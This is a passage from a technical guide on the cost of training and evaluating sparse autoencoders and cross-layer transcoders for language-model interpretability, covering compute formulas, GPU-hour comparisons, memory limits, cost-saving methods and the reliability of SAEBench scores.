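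Massive activations also affect which latents look important. When Delisle and Tan ranked latents in their GPT-2 SAEs by how much ablation hurt the model, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Each training run builds the dominant direction from a different group of latents whose other effects cancel out. Removing one latent stops those effects from cancelling, so the ablation has a large effect that reveals little about the model.

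Researchers can fix this without retraining by dropping latents whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01 from the ranking. This excluded less than 4% of the latents in use, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then had matches in other runs. The Gemma 2 models didn't have the problem. These rankings come from small SAEs trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, so the larger released SAEs may behave differently, but the check takes almost no compute.

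### When a later release fills the gap

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a few latents can make a model reason step by step when the prompt asks for a direct answer. The study needed SAE dictionaries for six models. Goodfire had released them for the two Llama models, and Gemma Scope 2 covered the two Gemma models. Nobody had released any for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B when the study appeared in January 2026, so the team trained its own on public text, using a free library's default settings.

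The new SAEs served their purpose. Steering five latents in Qwen3-4B at the first generated token raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 34.5% to 60.0%, compared with 61.1% for a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. Suppressing 25 of the latents under that prompt cut accuracy to 12.1%, which is good evidence that they matter.

Qwen-Scope came out four months later and covers neither of those models, but it does cover Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The study needed a range of models more than those exact sizes, so a team starting now could switch to the covered sizes without training any SAEs, provided the base-model SAEs work well enough on the chat versions. A team that insists on Qwen3-4B could use the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs once the weights are available, but would have only 16K latents. Neither release helps with Qwen3-0.6B.

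Public dictionaries also make results easier to check. The study reports a width of 26,624 for its Qwen3-4B SAE but steers a latent numbered 66,391, so at least one of those figures is wrong. With a shared dictionary, other researchers could look up the latent.

### Sorting questions by the dictionary they need

It makes sense to start by running a free dictionary on a sample of the study's own text, since a pass over a few million tokens costs less than a dollar. This can show whether the dictionary's error is much higher than on general text and whether any latents respond to the concept being studied. Fine-tuning is worth considering when a dictionary exists for the right site but fits the model or text poorly. Researchers need to train a new dictionary when no free one has the right site, type or width.

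| Question | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which latents are active when Gemma 3 12B's chat version refuses a request? | A release | Gemma Scope 2 has chat SAEs at every layer |
| How does Gemma 3 1B combine two facts to complete a sentence? | A release | Free transcoders and CLTs cover every layer |
| Which concepts does Gemma 2 2B lose after mild pruning with Wanda? | A release | SAEs for the full model still fit |
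| How does Qwen3-8B's chat version represent refusal at layer 20? | Fine-tuning | Qwen-Scope has a base-model SAE there, but the chat set stops at layer 8 |
| Which latents separate two similar diagnoses in Gemma 3 4B? | Fine-tuning on medical text, if the free SAEs don't separate them | General text may contain too few examples |
| What did further training change in Gemma 3 1B? | A release, then fine-tuning if the error rises | A poor fit could look like a change in the model |
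| How does Qwen3.5-27B pass information from layer to layer? | New transcoders | Qwen-Scope has only residual-stream SAEs |
| Does Gemma 3 27B represent a very rare concept at layer 35? | A wider SAE, if the free 256K one has no latent for it | The million-latent SAEs cover only four other layers |
| Does a latent disappear if certain documents are left out of the SAE's training text? | New SAEs, with and without the documents | The comparison requires control of the training text |

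## Training a specialised, wider or multi-layer dictionary

Training a few small SAEs can cost about a dollar, while training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on a mid-sized model can take thousands of GPU-hours. A short formula gives the amount of arithmetic, but real runs often take several times as long as the arithmetic alone would require.

### The arithmetic of training

During training, the model runs over a batch of text and supplies activations, the dictionary tries to reconstruct them, and an optimiser adjusts the dictionary's weights to reduce the error. The model itself doesn't change, so it only needs a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The dictionary needs about 6 FLOP: 2 for its own forward pass, 2 to work out how each weight should change, and 2 to pass the error back from one matrix to the one before it. If $N$ is the number of model parameters used, $P$ is the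 number of dictionary parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens:

$$C \approx 2NT + 6PT$$

$N$ covers only the layers up to the site being studied, because the model can stop there. If a researcher trains several dictionaries at once on the same activations, the first term counts only once, and each dictionary adds its own $6PT$.

The factor of 6 is slightly too high for an SAE. Training doesn't need to pass the error back through the encoder, because nothing comes before it, and this lowers the average to 5. The compute figures in *Group-SAE*, which proposes sharing one SAE among similar layers, also imply 5. The examples here still use 6 because other uncertainties are much larger.

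A dictionary with $M$ latents in total, trained on activations of $d$ numbers, has one encoder vector per latent. An SAE also has one decoder vector per latent, while a CLT spread over $L$ layers has about $L/2$ on average:

$$P_{\text{SAE}} = 2dM, \qquad P_{\text{CLT}} \approx \left(1 + \tfrac{L}{2}\right) dM$$

Most of the compute for training a small SAE goes to running the model. For an SAE with 16K latents at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the forward pass to that layer takes about 12 times as much arithmetic as training the SAE. The two are equal at a width of about 200,000 latents, and beyond that, training the SAE takes more. It therefore makes sense to train several small SAEs at once on the same forward pass, but a very wide SAE gains little from sharing it.

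### How well the formula predicts real runs

Karvonen reports that training six SAEs of width 16K for Gemma 2 2B on 200 million tokens takes about 6 hours on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. At 20 cents an hour, that costs about $1.20. The formula gives $5.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP for the six SAEs and about $4 \times 10^{17}$ for the forward pass to the middle layer. At half the card's rated speed, this would take a little over 7 hours, which is close to the reported time.

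The cost of 20 cents per SAE depends on training all six together. Training one alone would still require the whole forward pass, so it would cost about 60 cents.

The formula is less accurate for *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, the October 2025 study that trained 90 SAEs to compare their interpretability with their usefulness. It used two A800s to train 30 SAEs of width 16K for each of three models, on about 500 million tokens per run. The A800 is a version of NVIDIA's A100 for the Chinese market. It does arithmetic as fast as the A100, at about a third of the H100's speed. Training took 17 hours for Gemma 2 2B, 60 for Gemma 2 9B and 37 for Qwen 2.5 3B. The table doubles these figures to get GPU-hours. Its predictions assume half the rated speed and a single forward pass shared by all the SAEs for a model.

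| Run | Predicted GPU-hours | Reported GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 SAEs, Gemma 2 2B, 200 million tokens | 7 (RTX 3090) | 6 |
| 30 SAEs, Gemma 2 2B, 500 million tokens | 14 (A800) | 34 |
| 30 SAEs, Qwen 2.5 3B, 500 million tokens | 13 (A800) | 74 |
| 30 SAEs, Gemma 2 9B, 500 million tokens | 26 (A800) | 120 |

The October 2025 runs took two to six times as long as predicted. Some of the gap may come from repeated forward passes. For example, one pass for each of the five architectures would raise the prediction for Gemma 2 9B to 56 hours. A separate pass for every SAE would raise it to about 240 hours, twice the reported time, so at least some of the SAEs must have shared activations. The language model also processed only four sequences at a time, and small batches often leave a GPU partly idle.

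Training time can also vary for unclear reasons. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), a study that uses SAEs to choose training data, trained one SAE for Qwen3-1.7B in 116 A100-hours and another for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in 352. Both were trained on layer 27 with the same 80 GB of text. The second SAE took three times as many GPU-hours, even though it has only a little over half as many parameters and its model is slightly smaller. It ran on eight GPUs instead of four, so coordination between them may have wasted time.

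A researcher can use the formula to compare options, but should time a few hundred training steps before renting a machine for a week. The number of steps is known in advance, so this test gives a much better estimate of the total training time than the formula does.

### How width, tokens, layers and sparsity multiply

The dictionary's share of the compute is a product of several factors, so modest increases in a few of them can multiply into a very large one. The table starts with one small SAE for Gemma 2 9B, and each change is added to the earlier ones.

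| Change | H100-hours for the dictionaries | H100-hours for the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE, 16K latents, middle layer, 500 million tokens | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Widen it to 131K latents | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Train on 8 billion tokens | 25 | 37 |
| Train six versions with different sparsity | 150 | 37 |
| Repeat at all 42 layers | 6,300 | 80 |

The training in the last row costs about $19,000 at $3 an hour, which covers a single site in each layer and a single dictionary width. The dictionaries take more than 32,000 times as much arithmetic as in the first row. The compute for the forward pass grows much less, since it depends only on the number of tokens and the depth of the last layer studied.

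Few outside projects need every row. Someone who already knows the right layer can skip the factor of 42. The sparsity sweep is harder to skip because nobody knows in advance which setting will give readable latents. Repeating the training from different random starting weights can also multiply the compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), for example, trained four variants of one design from three random starts each, for a total of 12 SAEs. Each took about 3 H100-hours on 300 million tokens, or about 36 H100-hours for all 12. The paper's SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 H100-hours each, four times as long for five times the text.

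A single very wide SAE can also be expensive. An SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 1,048,576 latents has 7.5 billion parameters. Training it on 16 billion tokens takes $7.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or about 400 H100-hours. Running Gemma's forward pass to the middle layer adds about 75 H100-hours, bringing the total cost to around $1,400.

Gemma Scope 2 has no million-latent SAE at layer 35 of Gemma 3 27B, and training one would cost more per token. On 1 billion tokens, training it would take about 38 H100-hours and the forward pass about 17, for a total of $165. On 16 billion tokens, the total would be about $2,600. These figures assume ideal conditions, and the actual cost could be several times higher.

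Wider dictionaries also tend to be trained on more tokens. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps for their CLTs almost in proportion to the number of latents, so doubling the width nearly quadruples the training compute.

#### Whether a wider dictionary is worth it

The evidence that more width is worth the extra compute is mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained transcoders with widths from 32K to 1 million at one layer of Gemma 3 4B. At each width, it counted the latents that had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random start. The count rose from 9,800 at 32K to 20,400 at 256K, and then only to 22,000 at 1 million. The widest transcoder took 32 times as much arithmetic per token to train as the narrowest, but had little more than twice as many matched latents.

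The other latents may still be useful. Transcoders in the same study often had a latent for a specific two-word phrase, while single neurons almost never did. But finding a rare concept in only one of two dictionaries with a million latents each is weak evidence about the model.

A team looking for a common concept probably has no reason to go beyond a moderate width.

### Cross-layer transcoders

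A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covering the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B has about 14 parameters per latent for each activation dimension, while an ordinary transcoder has 2. With the same number of latents, the CLT therefore needs about seven times as much arithmetic.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of two CLTs for Gemma 2 models. The formula agrees closely with both:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
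|---|---|---|
| Latents, all layers together | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| FLOP by the formula | $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ | $7.1 \times 10^{21}$ |
| FLOP estimated by Ameisen and colleagues | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ |
| H100-hours they give | 210 | 3,844 |
| Cost at $3 an hour | $630 | $11,500 |

Training the CLT for the 9B model takes 18 times as much compute as training the one for the smaller model, although the 9B model is less than four times as large. The 9B model's CLT has 2.5 times as many latents and is trained on three times as many tokens. The longer activation vectors and extra layers increase the compute by a further factor of about 2.4.

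The close agreement doesn't prove that the hours are right. Ameisen and colleagues estimated their figures without training these CLTs, and they made the same assumption used here, that the GPUs reach half their rated speed.

One training run by outside researchers took about seven times as much GPU time as the formula predicts. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a free library for training CLTs and its use on Llama 3.2 1B. The CLT has 65,536 latents at each of the 16 layers, about a million in total. Training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours, which would cost about $410. The formula predicts about 20 H100-hours.

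Communication between GPUs is a likely reason. The library splits the latents across GPUs, and each GPU calculates what its own latents contribute to every layer's output. The GPUs then have to sum these contributions over the network for every batch. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a CLT needs more network traffic per GPU than ordinary transcoders do, by a factor equal to the model's number of layers. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, so its CLT needs 16 times as much.

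If the same factor of seven applied to the two Gemma CLTs, the smaller would take about 1,500 H100-hours ($4,400) and the larger 27,000 ($81,000). One run isn't enough to establish that factor, and a team with good engineers might do much better, but basing a grant application on the ideal figures would still be risky.

#### Memory during training

Training a dictionary takes far more memory than using it. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter. With the parameter itself and its gradient, that makes four numbers, or 16 bytes per parameter in 32-bit precision.

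The Llama CLT has about 19 billion parameters, so it needs around 310 GB of memory before activations, or at least four 80 GB H100s. By the same arithmetic, the CLT for Gemma 2 2B needs about 1 TB, or 13 H100s, and the one for the 9B model needs 6.3 TB, or about 80. A researcher with one H100 could not train the larger CLT this way, even with a budget for all 3,844 hours, because it would not fit in memory.

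#### Whether the extra decoders pay off

Ameisen and colleagues argue that CLTs are at least as good as ordinary transcoders for the same training compute. In their tests, CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others, because a CLT needs fewer latents in total to reach a given quality. They add that other groups may find ordinary transcoders easier to build or cheaper, and that these can still produce interesting results.

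For a small team, ordinary transcoders are usually a safer choice than a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The team can train them one layer at a time on one GPU, so a failed run wastes only one layer's compute, whereas a CLT's layers are all trained together. The later finding that CLTs can leave out intermediate steps of a computation also weakens the case for using the extra compute. A CLT makes more sense when shorter graphs matter a great deal, or when the study is about CLTs themselves.

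### Ways to lower the cost

#### Starting from a free dictionary

A released dictionary can reduce the compute needed for training even when it doesn't fit the project. Its latents point in useful directions, so training can start from them instead of from random weights. For example, starting from the SAEs that Chen and colleagues transferred to larger models could halve the training compute.

The saving could be larger when the model stays the same and only the text changes. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one of Gemma Scope's 131K SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on 200 million tokens of medical text. This takes about 1.6 H100-hours and costs $5, including the forward pass. Training an equivalent SAE from scratch on 8 billion tokens takes 62 H100-hours and costs $186. The 200 million tokens are an assumption, because nobody knows how much medical text would be enough. The researcher could check every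 50 million tokens whether the relevant latents are still improving.

Fine-tuning can change what a latent responds to, so old labels may no longer fit. The researcher needs to recheck at least the labels of any latents that matter to the result.

#### A short stage of end-to-end training

Ordinary training penalises an SAE for errors in reconstructing activations, even errors that don't affect the model's predictions. *End-to-end* training also penalises it for changing those predictions. This requires running the model twice on each batch, once with its true activations and once with the SAE's approximations, and then passing the error back through the layers after the SAE.

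Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, works out how much this can add when a researcher trains six SAEs at a middle layer:

- The extra forward pass and the backward pass make each batch four times as expensive.
- The model can no longer stop at the middle layer, which doubles the cost.
- The six SAEs can't share a pass, because each one changes the model's later layers differently. This multiplies the cost by six.

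Supplying activations can cost up to 48 times as much. End-to-end training would raise the cost of the six SAEs from $1.20 to roughly $25.

Karvonen proposes training the SAE normally, then switching to the combined objective for only the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20–50% of the gap between the model's loss with the SAE's approximations and its loss with the true activations. In his tests, the short stage usually matched or beat full end-to-end training and took about half the time. He expects savings of over 90% in other common situations, such as training on larger models or sharing activations among several SAEs.

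On Gemma 2 2B with only 20 active latents per token, the short stage did worse than full end-to-end training and had not fully converged. Results on SAEBench, the most widely used public test suite for SAEs, were mixed. SAEs with the older ReLU activation became better at isolating some concepts but worse at removing misleading associations from a classifier. Karvonen sees the most promise in circuit analysis, where a smaller reconstruction error leaves less of the model's behaviour unexplained.

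The same stage should also work on a free SAE and take about one H100-hour for Gemma 2 9B. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a different method, tested on SAEs from Gemma Scope, that keeps the SAE fixed and trains small additions to the model's weights so that the model works better with the SAE's approximations. Karvonen got slightly better results by fine-tuning the SAE, and combining the two methods added little. Fine-tuning the SAE also leaves the model unchanged, which matters when the researcher wants to explain the original model.

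#### Sharing one SAE among several layers

Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. *Group-SAE* uses this to train fewer SAEs. It measures the angle between activations at different layers, puts similar layers in a group and trains one SAE on activations drawn at random from the group. If $A$ is the cost of running the model, $B$ is the cost of training one SAE, $L$ is the number of layers and $G$ is the number of groups, the saving is:

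$$1 - \frac{A + GB}{A + LB}$$

The study tested three small Pythia models and trained each SAE on 1 billion tokens. For the 160-million-parameter model, 6 SAEs replaced 12 and saved 42.5% of the compute. For the 410-million-parameter model, 9 replaced 24 and saved 53.3%, and for the 1-billion-parameter model, 6 replaced 16 and saved 53.7%. The share of variance that the SAEs left unexplained rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, and interpretability scores hardly changed.

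A team could also save money by training a smaller SAE at every layer. At equal cost, the shared SAEs left 3–6% less variance unexplained than the smaller ones and degraded the model's predictions 16–21% less. Both options leave about the same number of latents to label, far fewer than training a full-sized SAE at every layer would.

Sharing an SAE across layers helps only with studies that need many layers, and it has been tested only on models of up to 1 billion parameters. It would save less compute when the SAEs are small and the model is large, because it doesn't reduce the compute needed for the forward pass. It also makes it harder to tell which layer a feature first appears in, so it suits a broad search better than a detailed study of a circuit.

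#### Skipping the inactive latents

Nearly all of a dictionary's latents are zero on any given token, but ordinary code multiplies by all of them. A *sparse kernel* is a GPU routine that looks up only the active latents' decoder vectors and adds them. Sparse kernels would help CLTs most because most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders. Ameisen and colleagues had not tried sparse kernels, but they estimate that the kernels could reduce a CLT's arithmetic by a factor of up to half the model's number of layers, which would be 13 for Gemma 2 2B.

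The practical gain will be smaller, because GPUs multiply full matrices efficiently but look up scattered vectors slowly. Draye and colleagues found that, for a dictionary with 32 times as many latents per layer as the activation has dimensions, the sparse method is faster only when fewer than about 100 latents are active. With 8 times as many, the limit is about 20.

A CLT usually starts training with far more active latents than that and becomes sparser as it learns. In the Llama run, the number fell below 100 about a third of the way through. The library therefore starts with ordinary multiplication and switches to sparse kernels automatically. Sparse kernels don't reduce the network traffic between GPUs, which may then take up most of the remaining time.

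#### Quantized training on one GPU

Memory often limits the width of a dictionary before money does. At 16 bytes per parameter, a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B takes 77 GB, which nearly fills an H100 before the model is loaded. Quantized training reduces memory use by storing some values with fewer bits.

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post by chanind-goodfire from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares eleven ways of quantizing sparse autoencoder (SAE) training. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 did almost no harm. The main problem came from quantizing Adam's running averages. With these stored in 8 bits, the SAE did about as well on ordinary classification tasks as with full precision, but its error was 23 times as large on the first token of a text, where activations are many times larger than usual.

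*Stochastic rounding* fixed most of this. Ordinary rounding always discards changes too small to store. Stochastic rounding rounds them up or down at random, so that many small changes still add up correctly on average. It reduced the error on first tokens to about twice that of full precision, took 1.6% more time per step and used no extra memory.

With 8-bit running averages, updates to the latents' thresholds in a JumpReLU dictionary were often too small to register. The dictionary ended up with 70 active latents per token, compared with 17 in an otherwise identical full-precision run. Keeping the thresholds' running averages in full precision largely solved the problem, though this rests on a single short test.

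At 262,144 latents, 8-bit training used 45% as much memory as full-precision training and ran 1.4 times as fast. A second technique recalculates some intermediate results instead of storing them, which halves memory use but makes each step 31–39% slower. With both techniques, an SAE with 1,048,576 latents trained on a single H100 alongside Gemma 2 2B and used 56.5 GiB of memory.

Each step of 4,096 tokens took 0.78 seconds, so 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours and cost $80. That is about three times what the formula predicts, but an individual could still afford it. The run lasted only 200 steps, which is enough to show that the SAE fits but not that it would be any good. The SAEs that chanind-goodfire tested for quality had at most half as many latents, and their scores on 113 classification tasks hardly differed across widths from 32K to 524K.

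Quantized training would help less with the larger gaps in current releases. A million-latent SAE for Gemma 3 27B takes about 68 GB even at 6 bytes per parameter, and the model takes another 54 GB. A researcher would need two H100s, or would have to store the activations before training the SAE.

### Which questions fall where

The table lists reported runs and ideal estimates in order of cost. It converts time on other GPUs to H100-hours using their relative speeds, except for the RTX 3090, for which it uses Karvonen's own price.

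| Dictionary | Compute | Approximate cost | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six 16K SAEs at one layer of Gemma 2 2B | 6 RTX 3090-hours | $1.20 | Does a new training rule work at all? |
| Transcoders for two small image models | 80 A40-hours | $40 | How does a model outside the language releases recognise an abstract concept? |
| Million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 500 million tokens | 27 H100-hours, from a short test | $80 | Does a small model represent a rare concept? |
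| 90 SAEs of width 16K for three models | 228 A800-hours | $210 | How do architecture and sparsity affect usefulness? |
| CLT for Llama 3.2 1B | 136 H100-hours | $410 | How does a small model with no free CLT combine several steps? |
| Million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 16 billion tokens | 475 H100-hours, ideal | $1,400 | What does one layer of a larger model represent in fine detail? |
| Transcoders for a study of tool use | 800 B200-hours | $5,400 | How does a model decide to call an outside program? |
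| CLT for Gemma 2 9B | 3,844 H100-hours, ideal | $11,500 | How do circuits run through a mid-sized model? |

The image models come from *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), which trained transcoders for two image encoders of about 86 million parameters each. The training took little compute largely because the encoders are small. The transcoders in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* took over a hundred times as much, although that figure includes debugging, which most of the other figures probably leave out.

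The lack of a released SAE for one layer of a small model is mainly an inconvenience, because even a student could afford to train one several times. A comparison that requires new SAEs, such as one that tests the effect of leaving certain documents out of the training text, also fits a student's budget if the researcher keeps the SAEs narrow and uses the same model for all of them.

The releases save far more compute when a question needs transcoders at every layer or a very wide dictionary for a large model. A small team with a good grant could afford to train one such dictionary, but probably not a second if the first turned out badly. It makes sense for that team to choose a model with free transcoders, even if another model would suit the question slightly better. Most outsiders still can't train cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for models of 9 billion parameters or more, because the training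 needs dozens of GPUs at once and people who can keep them busy.

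## Checking whether a dictionary is good enough

The scores producers publish aren't enough to tell whether a dictionary suits a particular study. Both Gemma Scope papers warn that the field has no agreed measure of quality. Ideally, researchers would compare a dictionary's latents with the features the model uses, but nobody has a list of those features. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as how closely the dictionary reconstructs the model's activations.

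Substitute measures such as reconstruction and sparsity can mislead. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical, infinitely wide SAE that uses only one latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate latent for each possible one, but it would explain nothing.

The same problem appears in real SAEs, though less severely. Karvonen and colleagues trained and tested over 200 SAEs of seven types. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best types but did best on five of eight tests at the usual sparsity levels. Widening the dictionary from 4K to 65K latents generally improved reconstruction but made most types worse at separating concepts. No L0 was best for every task either, so a producer can't optimise a dictionary for every user at once, and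 Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

### What the tests measure

SAEBench is a free suite of eight tests. The simplest ones measure reconstruction error and loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the SAE's approximation, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. Suppose these are 2.5, 2.7 and 12. The score is 0.98, even though the model typically gives the correct token about 18% less probability with the approximation. The score is high mainly because zeroing the activation raises the loss so much.

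*Sparse probing* tests whether a few latents capture a known concept, such as a text being in French. The software picks the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between French and other texts, then trains a classifier on those latents alone. The original test has 35 tasks from five datasets. A newer version, sae-probes, has 113 datasets and tunes its classifiers more carefully.

In *automated interpretation*, a language model reads 15 short passages in which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. It then gets 14 new passages, 10 of them random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions. If the latent is inactive on all the random passages, a model that always answers "none" scores 10/14, or 0.71, so a score of 0.80 is only 0.09 better than that.

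*Absorption* is a fault that the sparsity penalty encourages. An SAE may have one latent for words starting with S and another for the word "snake". Using both on "snake" is redundant, so training can teach the S latent to ignore that word. A researcher who trusts the label "starts with S" will then miss some cases. The test trains a probe to find the direction for each letter, then measures how much of that direction comes from latents other than the main ones:

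$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

$M$ is the contribution of the main latents, and $A$ is the contribution of the latents that replace them. If the "snake" latent supplies the whole S direction on that word, the score for that word is 1. The final score is an average over many words.

*RAVEL* tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing others. It copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language spoken there. It averages a score for making the intended change and a score for leaving everything else unchanged.

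Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) both remove groups of latents by setting them to zero. SCR starts with a classifier that has learned to guess someone's profession partly from their gender, then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how far the bias falls. TPP removes the latents for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. The remaining test, unlearning, measures whether suppressing latents can remove dangerous knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge.

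### Testing can take longer than training

Karvonen and colleagues timed the suite on an RTX 3090, using 16K-width SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Researchers can reuse the initial set-up for later SAEs.

| Test | Minutes per SAE | Minutes of set-up |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 45 | 45 |
| Absorption | 26 | 33 |
| Unlearning | 10 | 33 |
| Reconstruction and loss | 9 | 0 |
| Automated interpretation | 9 | 0 |
| SCR | 6 | 22 |
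| Sparse probing | 3 | 15 |
| TPP | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 110 | 152 |

The text of the same paper gives 65 minutes per SAE and 107 of set-up, which match the table without RAVEL.

Training six such SAEs together takes about six hours on the same card, and testing them takes 13.5 hours. At 20 cents an hour, the training costs $1.20 and the testing $2.70.

Testing takes longer on larger models. The October 2025 study *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* ran six of the tests on its 90 SAEs of width 16K, using two A800s. Its figures, in minutes per SAE, include a share of the set-up:

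| Model | Reconstruction | Interpretation | Absorption | Sparse probing | RAVEL | SCR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 10 | 54 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 7 | 9 | 15 | 8 | 17 | 16 | 72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 12 | 17 | 30 | 40 | 28 | 138 |

The larger Gemma model has about 3.5 times as many parameters as the smaller one, and its tests took 2.6 times as long. Sparse probing took 15 times as long, but automated interpretation took only 1.5 times as long, probably because much of that time is spent waiting for responses from an outside model. If the total kept growing at the same rate, testing one SAE for a 27-billion-parameter model would take about five hours.

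For all 90 SAEs, these tests add up to 132 hours, compared with 114 hours for training on the same two cards. The study also measured steering with AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered text. Steering 100 latents at six strengths on ten instructions took 15 hours per SAE for Gemma 2 2B and 23 for Gemma 2 9B. The steering tests for all 90 SAEs add up to 1,620 hours, which is seven times the GPU time used for training even if each run used only one of the two cards.

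### The price of model calls

Automated interpretation also requires paying for calls to an outside language model. David Chanin, one of SAEBench's creators, spent about $30 on these calls in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, his May 2026 audit of the suite. He tested four SAEs five times each, with 1,000 latents per test. He also reports a second set of runs with fixed latents, and it is unclear whether the $30 covers both sets, so the price is between about $0.75 and $1.50 per 1,000 latents.

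At that price, describing and scoring every latent in a 16K dictionary costs $12 to $25, which is 60 to 120 times the cost of training it. Doing the same for a dictionary with 262,144 latents costs $200 to $400, and doing it for dictionaries of that width at all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B costs $12,000 to $24,000. Labels therefore account for a large part of what a free release saves users who need the whole dictionary labeled.

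These prices are for the suite's default model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which is old and cheap. A newer model may write better descriptions but could cost several times as much. SAEBench collects its examples from only 2 million tokens of text, so a latent that is active once in a million tokens would have about two examples. A larger sample solves this, and running Gemma 2 2B over 100 million tokens costs only about $1.

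The AxBench ratings used the same model and cost about $5 per SAE, or $450 for all 90. That is about twice the estimated cost of training the SAEs.

### How much a score changes by chance

Chanin audited six of the tests. He left out unlearning, because it needs chat models, and absorption, because it measures one fault rather than overall quality. He first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has 65K latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. He changed only the random seed between runs, so any difference between a test's five scores was noise.

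If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs tested once each is:

$$|\Delta|^* = t\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The factor $t$, about 2.78, sets the confidence level at 95% and allows for the uncertainty in estimating $s$ from five runs.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
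|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
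| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

A gap of 0.02 between two SAEs is reliable on sae-probes but not on sparse probing with one latent. TPP is least reliable when it removes few latents. With ten removed, the smallest reliable difference was about 0.039, larger than the average score of 0.025. The pattern was similar on three other SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, although the noise varied by up to a factor of two.

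### Scores against a known answer

A test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs and seven sparsity levels, on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. He measured how closely each SAE's latents matched those directions, then checked whether the tests ranked the SAEs in a similar order. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

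Sparse probing did fairly well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on concepts that the SAEs had room to learn at least partly. But some of its tasks were too easy. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, even though the SAEs' match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP's correlation was −0.03 at its usual setting of ten latents. SCR's was 0.65 at the same setting but fell to −0.64 with 500 latents, where better SAEs tended to score lower. Even with ten latents, a perfect dictionary, made from the true directions, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 on variants of the artificial data, though each variant had only five trained SAEs.

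Chanin couldn't check automated interpretation or RAVEL this way, because they need real text or a real language model. Instead, he damaged a Gemma Scope SAE by shuffling its decoder directions among its latents, so that almost every latent wrote the wrong direction. The automated interpretation score stayed at 0.790, and the sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. Both tests use only the encoder, which the shuffling didn't change. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero.

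SCR and TPP can therefore detect a ruined dictionary, even though they rank working ones badly. The results for the other tests matter more to anyone planning to steer or ablate latents, because a dictionary can have excellent scores for probing and interpretation while its decoder is useless. A steering or ablation study therefore needs at least one test that changes latents and measures the effect.

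### Testing SAEs as they train

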